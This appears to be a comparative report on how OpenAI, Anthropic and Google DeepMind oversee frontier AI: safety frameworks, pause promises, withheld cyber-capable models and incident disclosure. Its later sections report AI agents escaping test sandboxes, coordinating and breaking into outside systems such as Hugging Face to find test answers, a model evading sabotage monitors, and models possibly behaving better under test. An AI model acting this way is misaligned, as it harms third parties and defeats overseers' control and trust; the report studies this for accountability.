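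Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist until August, left after 27 years at the company to start Discovery Loop, a public benefit corporation that aims to automate research. According to Nolan, he said that working outside a public company would leave room for decisions that aren't purely in its financial interests. Dean has an obvious reason to praise his new company, but he also knew Google's constraints well. Alphabet is a founding investor in Discovery Loop, so it is willing to fund a company with a public mission, at least when that company isn't the one that builds Gemini.

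The other concern is that no independent body can block what Alphabet's managers want to do. Google has tried outside oversight of AI a few times, with little success. In 2016 DeepMind appointed a panel of independent reviewers for its health work, who could investigate and publish criticism but not block a project. The panel ended after Google took over the health team. In 2019 Google announced an external advisory council on AI and abandoned it about a week later, after staff objected to one of the members.

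Governments can still restrict what Google DeepMind does, and its researchers can resign or, as some in London have done, try to form a union. But resignations come too late to prevent most decisions, and regulators usually learn about a model after the company does.

An outside veto would not guarantee good decisions either. The Long-Term Benefit Trust has never publicly opposed Anthropic's managers, and OpenAI's committee has made only two known formal requests for delay. But both bodies have at least some authority they could use if their members became worried enough. Google DeepMind relies almost entirely on the judgment of Kavukcuoglu, Pichai and the two founders, who have the money to be patient but no duty to put safety before Alphabet's interests.

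Alphabet could reduce this weakness without giving up ownership by appointing a few independent experts to the Responsibility and Safety Council, letting them see test results before a release, and promising to publish any case in which managers overrule them. This would be a much smaller concession than the nine-member board that Pichai rejected in 2017, and Alphabet's shareholders would lose very little.

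## Who decides whether a model is safe enough to release, and under what rules?

At OpenAI and Anthropic, senior managers decide whether a model is safe enough to release, while an internal body decides at Google DeepMind. Each company wrote its own safety framework and can rewrite it. OpenAI has the strictest written rule for an extremely dangerous model: it must stop developing the model until it has specified suitable safeguards. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its general promise to pause, and it now promises delays only in certain situations that depend on its competitors. Google DeepMind requires internal approval before a broad release but tells outsiders little about who gives it.

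### The three frameworks

Under all three frameworks, staff test a model for dangerous abilities and compare the results with capability thresholds.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework | Preparedness Framework, version 2 (April 2025) | Responsible Scaling Policy, version 3.4 (July 2026) | Frontier Safety Framework, version 3.1 (April 2026) |
| Risk areas | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattacks; AI that improves itself | Chemical and biological weapons; sabotage by AI; automated research | Weapons of mass destruction; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; AI research and loss of control |
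| What a dangerous result requires | Safeguards before release at the High level; a halt to development at the Critical level until OpenAI has specified safeguards | Safeguards that Anthropic plans for each threshold; no automatic halt | Stronger security, and a safety case before broad release |
| Who recommends | Safety Advisory Group | Staff experts, who draft a Risk Report | Staff, who prepare the safety case |
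| Who decides | The chief executive or a delegate | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | An internal governance body |
| Who can overrule them | The Safety and Security Committee | The board, through its general powers | Alphabet's management |

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Aviation and nuclear power companies use them too.

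OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* covers harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model is rated High if it makes known routes to such harm much easier, and Critical if it opens up new ones. The April 2025 rewrite cut the risk levels from four to these two and stopped tracking persuasion as a separate danger. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI said in August 2026 it was rewriting the framework again. OpenAI does not appear to have published a new version by early December.

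It is also unclear who now does the testing at OpenAI. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, but OpenAI says the team still exists.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is based on Critical Capability Levels, the points at which a model could cause severe harm without extra safeguards. The company added harmful manipulation to the risks it covers in September 2025. In April 2026 it added Tracked Capability Levels in some areas, a stricter security standard and a section on governance. An independent analysis, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, calls the update an improvement but finds the governance section thin and the framework too dependent on the company's own judgment.

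Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has four thresholds:

- A model could significantly help people with basic technical training to make known chemical or biological weapons.
- It could replace the scarce experts needed to develop new weapons, with effects comparable to COVID-19 or worse.
- People rely on it so heavily, and give it so much access, that it could plausibly commit sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely.
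- It could automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams. For now, Anthropic tests this only for AI research.

A model crosses the last threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times their cost. Anthropic also counts the threshold as crossed if the pace of AI progress doubles, probably because of automation, and seems likely to keep accelerating. Doubling means that two years of progress happen in one. For example, if computing power and algorithmic efficiency each normally triple in a year, their combined effect grows ninefold. At double the pace, it would grow 81-fold (9 × 9).

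In July 2026 Anthropic clarified that steady progress would not meet this second test, even if progress would have been much slower without AI, because it thinks the threshold should detect the start of runaway self-improvement. That is sensible, but it means AI could do a large part of Anthropic's research without crossing the threshold, as long as it could not yet replace all the researchers.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

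Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, implied that the company would temporarily stop training more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording. The May 2025 version, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), still described a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

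Version 3.0 removed this commitment. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says it cannot promise to follow the industry recommendations on its own because less careful competitors could overtake it. It acknowledges that this situation had not yet arisen, so it dropped the commitment before ever having to pause because of it.

The policy still contains promises about delays, but they depend on competitors:

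| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has, or will soon have, a highly capable model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | To delay as needed until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer thinks it has a significant lead |
| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong safety case | To match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and delay as needed until it can |
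| One competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

"Highly capable" here refers only to models that cross the threshold for automated AI research. A model that could help a student make a biological weapon would not trigger either promise to delay unless it also crossed that threshold. Anthropic says it will maintain or improve its protections against such weapons, including automatic filters and controls against theft of the model.

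The promises also do not cover the most likely kind of race, a close one in which at least one competitor is careless. Anthropic would not have a clear lead and could not say that all its competitors had strong safety measures, so its policy would leave it free to continue.

The person who led the rewrite defends it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, pointing out that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had specifically warned that it might do so if other developers did not make similar commitments. They concede that people could easily think Anthropic had made a binding promise to pause even if others did not, and that Anthropic was responsible for this impression. A commenter on the LessWrong version replies that Anthropic employees had never described the policy to him as conditional on what other companies did. The commenter has the better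 argument about what readers were entitled to expect, because reserving the right to revise a promise is different from making it conditional on others doing the same.

Williams and Freund also warn in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that competitors may use the change as an excuse to weaken their own rules.

Some later revisions went the other way. In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that it could still pause whenever it thought it appropriate, and it now says it would "strongly consider" doing so even when the policy doesn't require it. Neither statement obliges it to pause. Another, more useful April revision lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust demand an outside review of a Risk Report and veto the choice of reviewers.

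Before the July version, all staff with regular clearance could read the unredacted report. Now Anthropic must share it with at least 200 employees, about 4% of its September workforce, and the others get a version with minimal redactions. Anthropic wants to protect very sensitive information as the company grows, but fewer employees will be able to notice if the public version leaves out something important.

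### Pauses at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) also allows the company to relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the danger had changed, publicly acknowledge that it was adjusting its requirements, and conclude that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. Unlike Anthropic, OpenAI kept its basic rule and added an exception.

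During 2026, OpenAI promised more caution in training. In September, it wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, a method of training by trial and error. It called full safety cases an aspiration and said it was still working on a framework to codify the practice. This requirement would be stricter than a check before release, but until OpenAI finishes the framework, it is hard to say what would count as a violation.

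Google DeepMind never made as firm a promise to pause as Anthropic once did, and treated a pause as one possible response to a dangerous result. It also says its security measures bring their full benefit only if the whole industry adopts them, according to ConductAtlas' *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework*. A thief who can't steal one company's model may be able to steal a similar one elsewhere.

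### Models that never leave the company

A release decision comes too late to prevent some incidents, such as the Hugging Face break-in. A company may also use a model for its own research long before customers see it.

OpenAI has published the most detailed rules for this period. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) describes the document OpenAI issued on 18 November. OpenAI must review both a model and its safeguards before the model moves from research to internal deployment, and again before it moves to external deployment.

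During research, OpenAI keeps the model off the internet and can stop its output within 35 seconds of an order. During internal deployment, employees use the model for real work, and it can reach the internet and the company's Slack messages and source code. Before this stage, OpenAI therefore tests whether the model behaves as intended and whether people can monitor it. The Safety Advisory Group may check decisions at each stage but does not have to check all of them.

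OpenAI has also made pausing the default when a warning is unclear. Its monitoring system checks for signs of unauthorised access, data theft and attempts to defeat safeguards. If it finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams, which are supposed to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This rule is valuable because staff under pressure would otherwise have to justify stopping. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it covers.

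Anthropic's policy focuses on disclosure. If the company decides that an internal model could pose much greater risks of sabotage or automated research than any it has publicly analysed, it must publish an analysis within 30 days. Its regular Risk Reports must also cover models that do large-scale, fully autonomous research. But outsiders may learn about such a model only after it has been in use inside the company for weeks.

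In September 2025, Google DeepMind extended its safety-case reviews to large internal deployments of models that could greatly speed up AI research (Google DeepMind, 2025). Reviewing a model before it is in wide use is better than reporting on it afterwards, but the reviewers work for the company.

### Outside testers

No outside tester can veto a release at any of the three, but the companies differ in when they must give testers access and what the testers may publish.

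Under its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI works with third parties to test models and look for weaknesses in its safeguards. On 16 November it announced a pilot that places assessors from Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce inside the company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out arrangements for secure on-site work, talking to employees, settling disputes and publishing the results. The pilot addresses one demand of the researchers OpenAI dismissed in October, who had asked it to keep its promise of long-term access for evaluators. The pilot is too new to show what OpenAI will do when an assessor wants to publish something damaging.

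Anthropic must get a full outside review of a Risk Report only if the report covers a highly capable model and its public version omits important information, or if the Trust asks for a review. Reviewers see an almost unredacted report and may publish criticism of it. They must have no financial interest in Anthropic, and the company asks them to comment within 30 days. Managers approve the report before the board and the Trust receive it, and reviewers may receive it up to a week after them. A review could therefore influence the next decision more than the current one. Anthropic says it wants reviews to come earlier in future.

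Google DeepMind says only that it involves external parties "where required or appropriate", so it can decide for itself whether outside testing is necessary, unless the law requires it.

### A model that crosses the highest cyber threshold

Suppose tests suggest that a new model, given the right tools, can find unknown security flaws and exploit them in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains the company's Critical threshold for cyberattacks this way. Suppose also that managers want to release the model because a competitor is only a few weeks behind.

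At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group judges whether the model has crossed the threshold. If it has, OpenAI must halt development until it has specified suitable safeguards. The group then recommends what to do, and Altman or a delegate decides. If either approves the release, the Safety and Security Committee can still block it.

The framework doesn't specify the safeguards that a Critical model needs. OpenAI had planned to specify them before any model reached that level, but classified Astra as Critical without having done so. It had already restarted its largest training run on 28 August, and Not For Private Gain argues that it was improvising protections the framework should have contained. OpenAI had at least described many of its new protections publicly by then, but a company that writes the standard after seeing the model can choose one the model can meet. The framework also lets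 OpenAI decide how to treat inconclusive tests. OpenAI was cautious with Astra and started adding protections while the evidence was still preliminary.

The result would not cross any threshold in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, because the policy has none for cyberattacks. A separate document that Anthropic wrote for regulators does cover them. Under the main policy, Anthropic would have to publish a risk analysis when it released a model significantly more capable than those it had already analysed, but it would not have to delay the release because of the model's hacking ability. The model might cross the policy's sabotage threshold if employees relied on it heavily and gave it access to important systems, but even then the policy does not require an automatic halt.

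Dario Amodei and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final judgment on each Risk Report and the plans that depend on it. The policy doesn't specify what happens if they disagree. The board and the Trust normally hear about the decision afterwards. They must approve the report in advance only if Anthropic's case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that competitors' models already create similar risks.

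This exception could give managers a reason to argue that their safeguards are good enough, even if what they think is closer to the argument that a competitor is just as dangerous. They can approve a report based on the first argument themselves, but they need the approval of the board and the Trust for one based on the second. A board that disagreed could still intervene through its ordinary powers, but it would have to act on its own initiative.

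At Google DeepMind, the cyber result would call for stronger security and a safety case. The internal governance body would have to approve the safety case before a broad release, but it is less clear whether a release to a few selected customers needs the same approval. If the body refused, Kavukcuoglu or Pichai could try to change its decision or its membership.

Anthropic might still restrict the model's release despite having no cyber threshold, since companies sometimes do more than their rules require. But if managers wanted to go ahead, only OpenAI has a body with explicit authority to stop this release.

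### What the law adds

California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it. They must also publish a report when they release a new frontier model, tell the state about serious safety incidents and send it summaries of the risks from their internal use of models. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for each violation. The law also protects some whistleblowers.

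The law does not specify which thresholds or safeguards a framework must contain, and no official has to approve a model. A developer can also weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. In its post on complying with the law, Anthropic accurately wrote that SB 53 ensures companies can't abandon their commitments "quietly", since they have to publish the change.

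The penalty is small for companies of this size. In the first nine months of 2026, Anthropic took in an average of $1 million about every 12 minutes. A public finding that it had broken its own safety rules would probably hurt it more than the penalty.

The European Union's AI Act allows larger fines. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Anthropic, 3% of revenue for those nine months alone would be about $1 billion.

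The Act requires providers of the most capable models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, meaning those that could affect society on a large scale. A voluntary code of practice explains one way to do this, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it. The code covers four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. METR (2025) has drafted an example framework, based mainly on the code, in which a developer sets risk tiers and then decides whether the risk is acceptable.

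Signatories agree to go ahead with a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. This is the closest either set of rules comes to an enforceable promise to pause, and it doesn't depend on whether competitors pause too. But developers still choose much of the standard they judge themselves by, so the Commission's power to question their reasoning matters as much as the fines.

The Act also generally exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. Under the code, developers should manage risks throughout a model's life, but it is unclear how far the Commission could enforce this for a model a company uses only internally.

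### Separate rules for regulators

In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to show how it complies with SB 53 and the European code. Not For Private Gain calls it a watered-down version of the Preparedness Framework and identifies four differences.

| | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Models that reach the Critical level | OpenAI stops further development | No equivalent rule |
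| Outside experts | OpenAI works with them on tests of models and safeguards | OpenAI "may" ask for their input |
| Safety Advisory Group | Has responsibility for judging threats, thresholds and safeguards | No equivalent assignment |
| Internal models | Covered | Mostly not covered |

The differences matter because California can penalise OpenAI for breaking the second document. If OpenAI kept developing a Critical model without suitable safeguards, it would break the first, stricter document but might not break the second.

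OpenAI answers that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach and includes practices that go beyond the law, while the new document applies the relevant parts to specific legal duties. That is a reasonable explanation for having two documents, since a company that faced penalties for every ambitious promise would probably make fewer of them. But it also confirms the critics' main point, that OpenAI has kept some of its most important promises out of the document that regulators can most easily enforce.

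The new document is narrower in some ways, but it also covers harmful manipulation and loss of control, which are not among the three main risk areas in the Preparedness Framework. SB 53 requires developers to explain how they manage catastrophic risks from internal use, so California could object if OpenAI's document did not explain this adequately. The law also forbids materially misleading statements about how a company manages catastrophic risk, so OpenAI might still violate it if it claimed to follow the Preparedness Framework but did not.

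Anthropic had separated its rules in a similar way five months earlier. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) reports that Anthropic was the first major developer to explain how it would comply with SB 53. Its Frontier Compliance Framework covers cyberattacks, weapons, sabotage and loss of control, and Anthropic describes its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary. The criticism of OpenAI partly applies to Anthropic because its promises to delay models are in the voluntary policy. On cyberattacks, though, the compliance framework goes further than the voluntary policy, because it sorts models into tiers for a risk for which the policy sets no threshold.

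Google DeepMind does not appear to have published a separate document of this kind. If Google uses the Frontier Safety Framework to comply with SB 53, California could enforce all of it, including the rule that an internal body must approve a safety case before a broad release.

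## What has each done when a model seemed too dangerous to release?

Anthropic and OpenAI each held back a model in 2026 because it was very good at hacking. Anthropic waited nine weeks before it offered a model of the same class to the public. OpenAI released its model within four weeks of announcing its concern. There is no public case of Google DeepMind delaying a Gemini model for safety reasons. It has released some models late or only to selected users, but the known reasons are technical, and Google has not explained the other cases.

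### Early decisions

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that wrote fairly convincing text, but published only a small version because it worried that people would use the full model to produce spam and disinformation. It then released larger versions in stages and the full model in November, after finding no strong evidence of misuse. Critics called the delay a publicity stunt. Dario Amodei, who helped write the GPT-2 paper, and Jack Clark, who defended the staged release as OpenAI's policy director, later co-founded Anthropic.

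Google showed a capable chatbot, LaMDA, in 2021, well before ChatGPT, but did not open it to the public. The Wall Street Journal later reported that executives had told its developers, including Noam Shazeer, that LaMDA did not meet the company's standards for safety and fairness. Google also had a search business and a reputation to protect, so safety was probably not the only reason. Anthropic kept its first version of Claude for research in 2022.

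OpenAI's launch of ChatGPT in November 2022 ended this restraint. The model behind it was not much better than those OpenAI already sold to developers, so the company had little reason to think the launch dangerous. Within four months, Google and Anthropic had both released their own chatbots. OpenAI was more careful with the stronger GPT-4, which it finished training in August 2022 and released in March 2023, after months of safety work.

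### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic let its staff start using an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026, after spending 24 hours checking that the model was unlikely to damage the company's own systems. It had never done such a check before, according to its *System Card* (2026). In later tests, the model found unknown security flaws in major operating systems and web browsers and worked out how to exploit them without human help.

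On 7 April, Anthropic announced that it would not make the model generally available. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes some of what the model had found:

- A flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, had gone unnoticed for 27 years. It let an attacker crash any machine running the system just by connecting to it.
- A flaw in the video software FFmpeg was in a line of code that automated tools had tested five million times.
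- Several flaws in Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, could together give an ordinary user complete control of a machine.

Anthropic gave 11 large partners, including Google, Microsoft and Apple, access to the model, along with more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software. They could use it only for cybersecurity. By June the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and Anthropic was inviting about 150 more organisations to join, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

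The system card states that the Responsible Scaling Policy did not require this restriction. Anthropic therefore did more than its main safety rules required, but those rules set no cyber threshold, so outsiders could not tell when a wider release would be acceptable. It is unclear who at Anthropic made the decision, or whether the board or the Long-Term Benefit Trust had a say.

Many partners had been using the model for several weeks when Anthropic announced it and published its risk assessment. For a model that Anthropic considered this dangerous, it would have been better to publish the assessment before giving other companies access.

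### Claude Fable 5

On 9 June, Anthropic released a newer model in two forms. Claude Fable 5 was for general use, and Claude Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, was for approved organisations. If someone asks Fable 5 a sensitive question about cybersecurity or biology, a weaker model, Opus 4.8, answers instead, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The user gets a message about the switch. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Anthropic also keeps business customers' data for 30 days to help deal with malicious use.

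Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) pointed out that Anthropic had gone in less than three months from considering no existing safeguards sufficient to selling a public version. This was less of a reversal than it sounds, because Anthropic had said in April that it wanted to release such models eventually and would first try new safeguards on a less dangerous one. It also continued to restrict the hacking ability itself. In October, it let qualifying security professionals apply for three levels of access.

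Anthropic later suspended access to both new models, then restored it. In its notice, Anthropic apologised for the disruption but did not say whether the problem was related to safety.

The direct cost of the restriction was small. Anthropic promised partners up to $100 million in free use, less than its average daily revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. It also gave up nine weeks of wider sales of its best model, but it might not have had the computing power to serve many more customers. When Fable 5 came out, most subscribers could use it at no extra charge only until 22 June. After that they had to use credits until Anthropic could include it in their plans again, according to TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic launches derivative version of Mythos model with Claude Fable 5*. This suggests computing power was limited, which would have been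 a second reason to restrict access in April, though Anthropic did not give that reason.

Anthropic also benefited commercially. Some of the world's largest companies got used to relying on Mythos for security. Once their free credits ran out, they would pay $25 per million tokens (fragments of words) of input and $125 per million of output. Fable 5 cost twice as much as Opus 4.8, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026).

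### Was the warning about Mythos marketing?

A company that withholds a product because it is too powerful also advertises that power, and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares. In *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, Marcus quotes a sceptic who complained that people could not evaluate the model themselves and thought Anthropic was planting seeds in "the hype garden". Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, dismissed the reaction as "drama" and argued that smaller or cheaper models could achieve similar results, according to the law firm Stephenson Harwood.

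Some outsiders could evaluate Mythos. The UK government's AI Security Institute, in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, found a significant improvement on simulated multi-step attacks. But Quinn reported for the technology site Digit that the institute's tests could not establish whether Mythos could seriously harm well-defended systems.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed all the public evidence it could find and separated the skill of finding a flaw from that of building an exploit, a working attack that uses the flaw.

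Epoch AI combined about 15 sets of tests, which mostly measure the second skill, and found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a plausible range of three to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released around the same time, was only two or three months ahead. Some sceptics had seen little difference between the two models because they looked at results from an early, weaker version of Mythos, or at tests on which both models scored close to the maximum.

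The evidence on finding flaws is more mixed. At 21 notable organisations, the number of serious flaws on public record in May was about 3.6 times the 2025 baseline. But Project Glasswing also paid for far more searching, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had already checked their code with several AI tools. Mythos then found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

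LeCun's argument was therefore reasonable about finding flaws but weak about exploiting them. Epoch AI concluded that the model's abilities were not just "hype", and that if everyone had them, people would probably have to repair software much faster to prevent a big rise in successful attacks. That is a good reason to give defenders a head start, even if the announcement was also excellent publicity. A seven-month lead suggested that other developers would catch up by about November, but OpenAI had a comparable problem by August.

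### OpenAI's Astra

On the evening of 6 August, OpenAI concluded from a few days of tests that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in its unreleased model Astra. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). Axios reported in *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) that OpenAI had voluntarily told the White House it planned to delay the release. Axios said this might be the first time a frontier developer had committed to slowing work on its own model because of cyber risks.

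OpenAI then stopped several kinds of work for different reasons, though people often describe this as one pause. It paused some of the work in response to its agents' break-in at Hugging Face in July, which did not involve Astra.

| What OpenAI held back | Main reason | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| Research runs in which frontier models could execute code or reach the internet | The break-in | Until OpenAI had checked each type of work |
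| Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | The break-in | Two weeks |
| The largest planned training run, for future versions of Astra | To set higher standards for safety and security during training | Until 28 August |
| Work with Astra that did not meet new security rules | Astra's possible Critical rating | From 7 August; much of it was still paused on 18 August |
| Astra's release | To strengthen protection against misuse and unauthorised actions | Until 3 September |

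OpenAI had not announced a release date for Astra before the warning, so outsiders can't tell how much of the 27 days between the warning and the release was a delay.

By 1 September, OpenAI had stronger evidence. Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can exploit known flaws. Because the model might have seen those flaws in its training data, OpenAI built another test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. Astra did much better on it than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also used two previously unknown flaws. In a separate expert-led assessment, it found a way to take over a well-protected browser and run commands on the computer running it. OpenAI then gave Astra the Critical rating, its first for any model.

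OpenAI announced this rating four days after restarting its largest training run. It says the new safety and security requirements were in place by then, so the timing doesn't show that it broke its rules. But the run was meant to produce successors to Astra, and OpenAI resumed it before the public knew how dangerous the company thought Astra was.

Altman or his delegate would have decided whether to release Astra. It is unclear whether the Safety and Security Committee asked for more time, because its two known requests for delay came before the warning about Astra.

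OpenAI first released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September to selected organisations in a programme called Daybreak Access, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Business and Pro customers started getting the model only a day later, as Hall (2026) reports in *OpenAI releasing major upgrade to ChatGPT and Codex with GPT-6 Astra*. OpenAI at first limited the most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers, a restriction much like Anthropic's, and planned to give more defenders access later.

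### How good were Astra's safeguards?

OpenAI trained Astra to refuse harmful requests more reliably. When testers used tricks to get forbidden help with hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of the time, compared with 59% for Sol. Other protections, such as automatic filters, still have to catch the remaining requests, about one in 12.

OpenAI also tested whether Astra would misbehave without a malicious user. It gave Astra and Sol very hard hacking tasks, along with a tempting opportunity to attack the surrounding systems instead. Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to do this in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. This is encouraging, but a model may behave better than usual when a task looks like a test. Six days after the release, OpenAI added a warning to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that finding no failures in its tests did not establish that the model was reliable everywhere.

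As a further safeguard, OpenAI monitors Astra's reasoning and actions when customers let it use tools, and can stop it automatically. But OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that Astra is harder to monitor than Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its reasoning, and when researchers told it to carry out certain kinds of sabotage, the company's monitors sometimes failed to catch it. OpenAI deserves credit for publishing this, but it released its most dangerous model while one of the main protections against that model was getting weaker.

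OpenAI wrote in August that its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but gave no total. Monitoring customers' use also takes a lot of computing power. But the Critical rating helped OpenAI present Astra as a historic advance. At the launch, OpenAI said Astra was better than Anthropic's most advanced models and came meaningfully close to AGI, according to Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026). The charge of marketing applies here too, though a company that stops training to get attention risks delaying its next model.

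### Gemini's delays

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without a safety report. It called the release experimental, although anyone could use the model. It published a short report about three weeks later and a more detailed one later in April. In August 2025, 60 British politicians signed a letter accusing Google DeepMind of breaking promises about openness it had made at an international summit in Seoul. Google said it was keeping its commitments.

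In this case, Google released the model before it published the report. It may have done all the necessary tests before the release, but customers and independent researchers could not check the results when they started using the model. Calling the model "experimental" was a poor excuse, because a model's risks depend on what it can do and who can use it.

Gemini 3.5 Pro was late because of its weak programming skills, according to the engineers who spoke to Nolan. Google presented it in May 2026 and promised to release it the following month, but missed that date and another in mid-July. A Google spokesperson said in August that the model was in testing. That could include safety tests, but neither the engineers nor the spokesperson said a dangerous ability had caused the delay. Google released three smaller models in the meantime.

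Only selected users had access to Gemini 4 Carbon when it took first place on the testing firm Artificial Analysis's index on 28 October 2026. Google's reason for limiting access is unknown, so Carbon can't count as evidence that Google DeepMind holds back dangerous models. The limited access looks like the first stage of the Mythos and Astra releases, and Google may have been waiting for approval of a safety case. But companies also start with a few users to find faults or because they are short of computing power.

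## What did each do when its own models broke into outside systems?

OpenAI and Anthropic each told the public within a week of first discovering that their models had broken into other organisations' systems. Google knew about its cases for about seven weeks and confirmed them only after the Wall Street Journal reported them. OpenAI had the best chance of preventing its break-in, because its staff had seen warning signs for weeks.

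In most of the cases, a model taking a hacking test reached the internet when its developer believed it could not. It then used exposed passwords or security flaws to enter real systems and look for the test's answer. The Anthropic and Google cases happened in tests built by Irregular, a company that evaluates models for several developers. The table also covers a separate case at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). All dates are in 2026.

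| | OpenAI | Anthropic, first three | Anthropic, fourth | AISI's tests | Google |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event | 11–13 July | From April; exact dates unknown | January | 25–28 July | May |
| Internal discovery | 19–20 July | 24 July | August or early September | 28 July, by AISI | Late July, from Irregular |
| Notice to those affected | 20 July | 27 July; Anthropic had not reached one of the three by 30 July | By 9 September; exact date unknown | GitHub by 4 August; other dates unknown | By 18 September; exact date unknown |
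| Public disclosure | 21 July | 30 July | 9 September | 4 August | 18 September |
| Outside investigation | METR and Redwood Research | METR | METR | METR review planned | None known |
| Remedy | Shut down the main model involved; isolated research systems; expanded monitoring | Paused hacking tests; added live monitoring; set rules for outside testers | Searched far more records; added new pre-release tests | Tighter internet controls; live monitoring | Irregular changed its testing; any changes inside Google unknown |

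### OpenAI's missed warnings

In late May, a team at OpenAI noticed an agent exchanging messages with other agents and reaching the internet without permission, according to OpenAI's technical report on the incident. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert, and staff traced the activity to a hacking test. The responders on duty advised that nobody needed to stop it.

A week later, the agents overloaded an internal server. Staff found that someone or something had gained administrator-level control of it. They took the server offline and fixed the weaknesses they knew about. OpenAI resumed its hacking tests on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet the next day.

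The June decision is easier to excuse, since suspicious activity is normal in a hacking test. By 7 July, OpenAI had much stronger evidence that its test environment could not contain the agents, yet it restarted within two days. It says the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet understand that the agents were communicating, or why that mattered. Some of their staff had known about the messages since June, so the company failed to get important information to the leaders who needed it. OpenAI has not said who approved the restart.

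Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an AI agent had attacked it. The next day OpenAI contacted the company as a customer, to find out whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI investigated further only after another internal alert on 19 July, and found passwords that connected its agents to the attack. It told Hugging Face on 20 July and the public a day later.

OpenAI disclosed the attack quickly, but it could hardly have kept it secret, because Hugging Face had already reported it to the police and was investigating. According to Not For Private Gain, about 700 agents carried out more than 17,000 actions in the attack over a weekend.

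OpenAI's first announcement (2026) did not mention the earlier alerts. Two days later, Brockman avoided journalists' questions and said the company was still investigating (Fortune, 2026). Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, contrasted Hugging Face's detailed account with OpenAI's short update. The full history came out only in late August, when OpenAI published its technical report and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) covered it. A proper investigation takes time, but OpenAI could have disclosed much sooner that it had stopped and restarted the tests in July.

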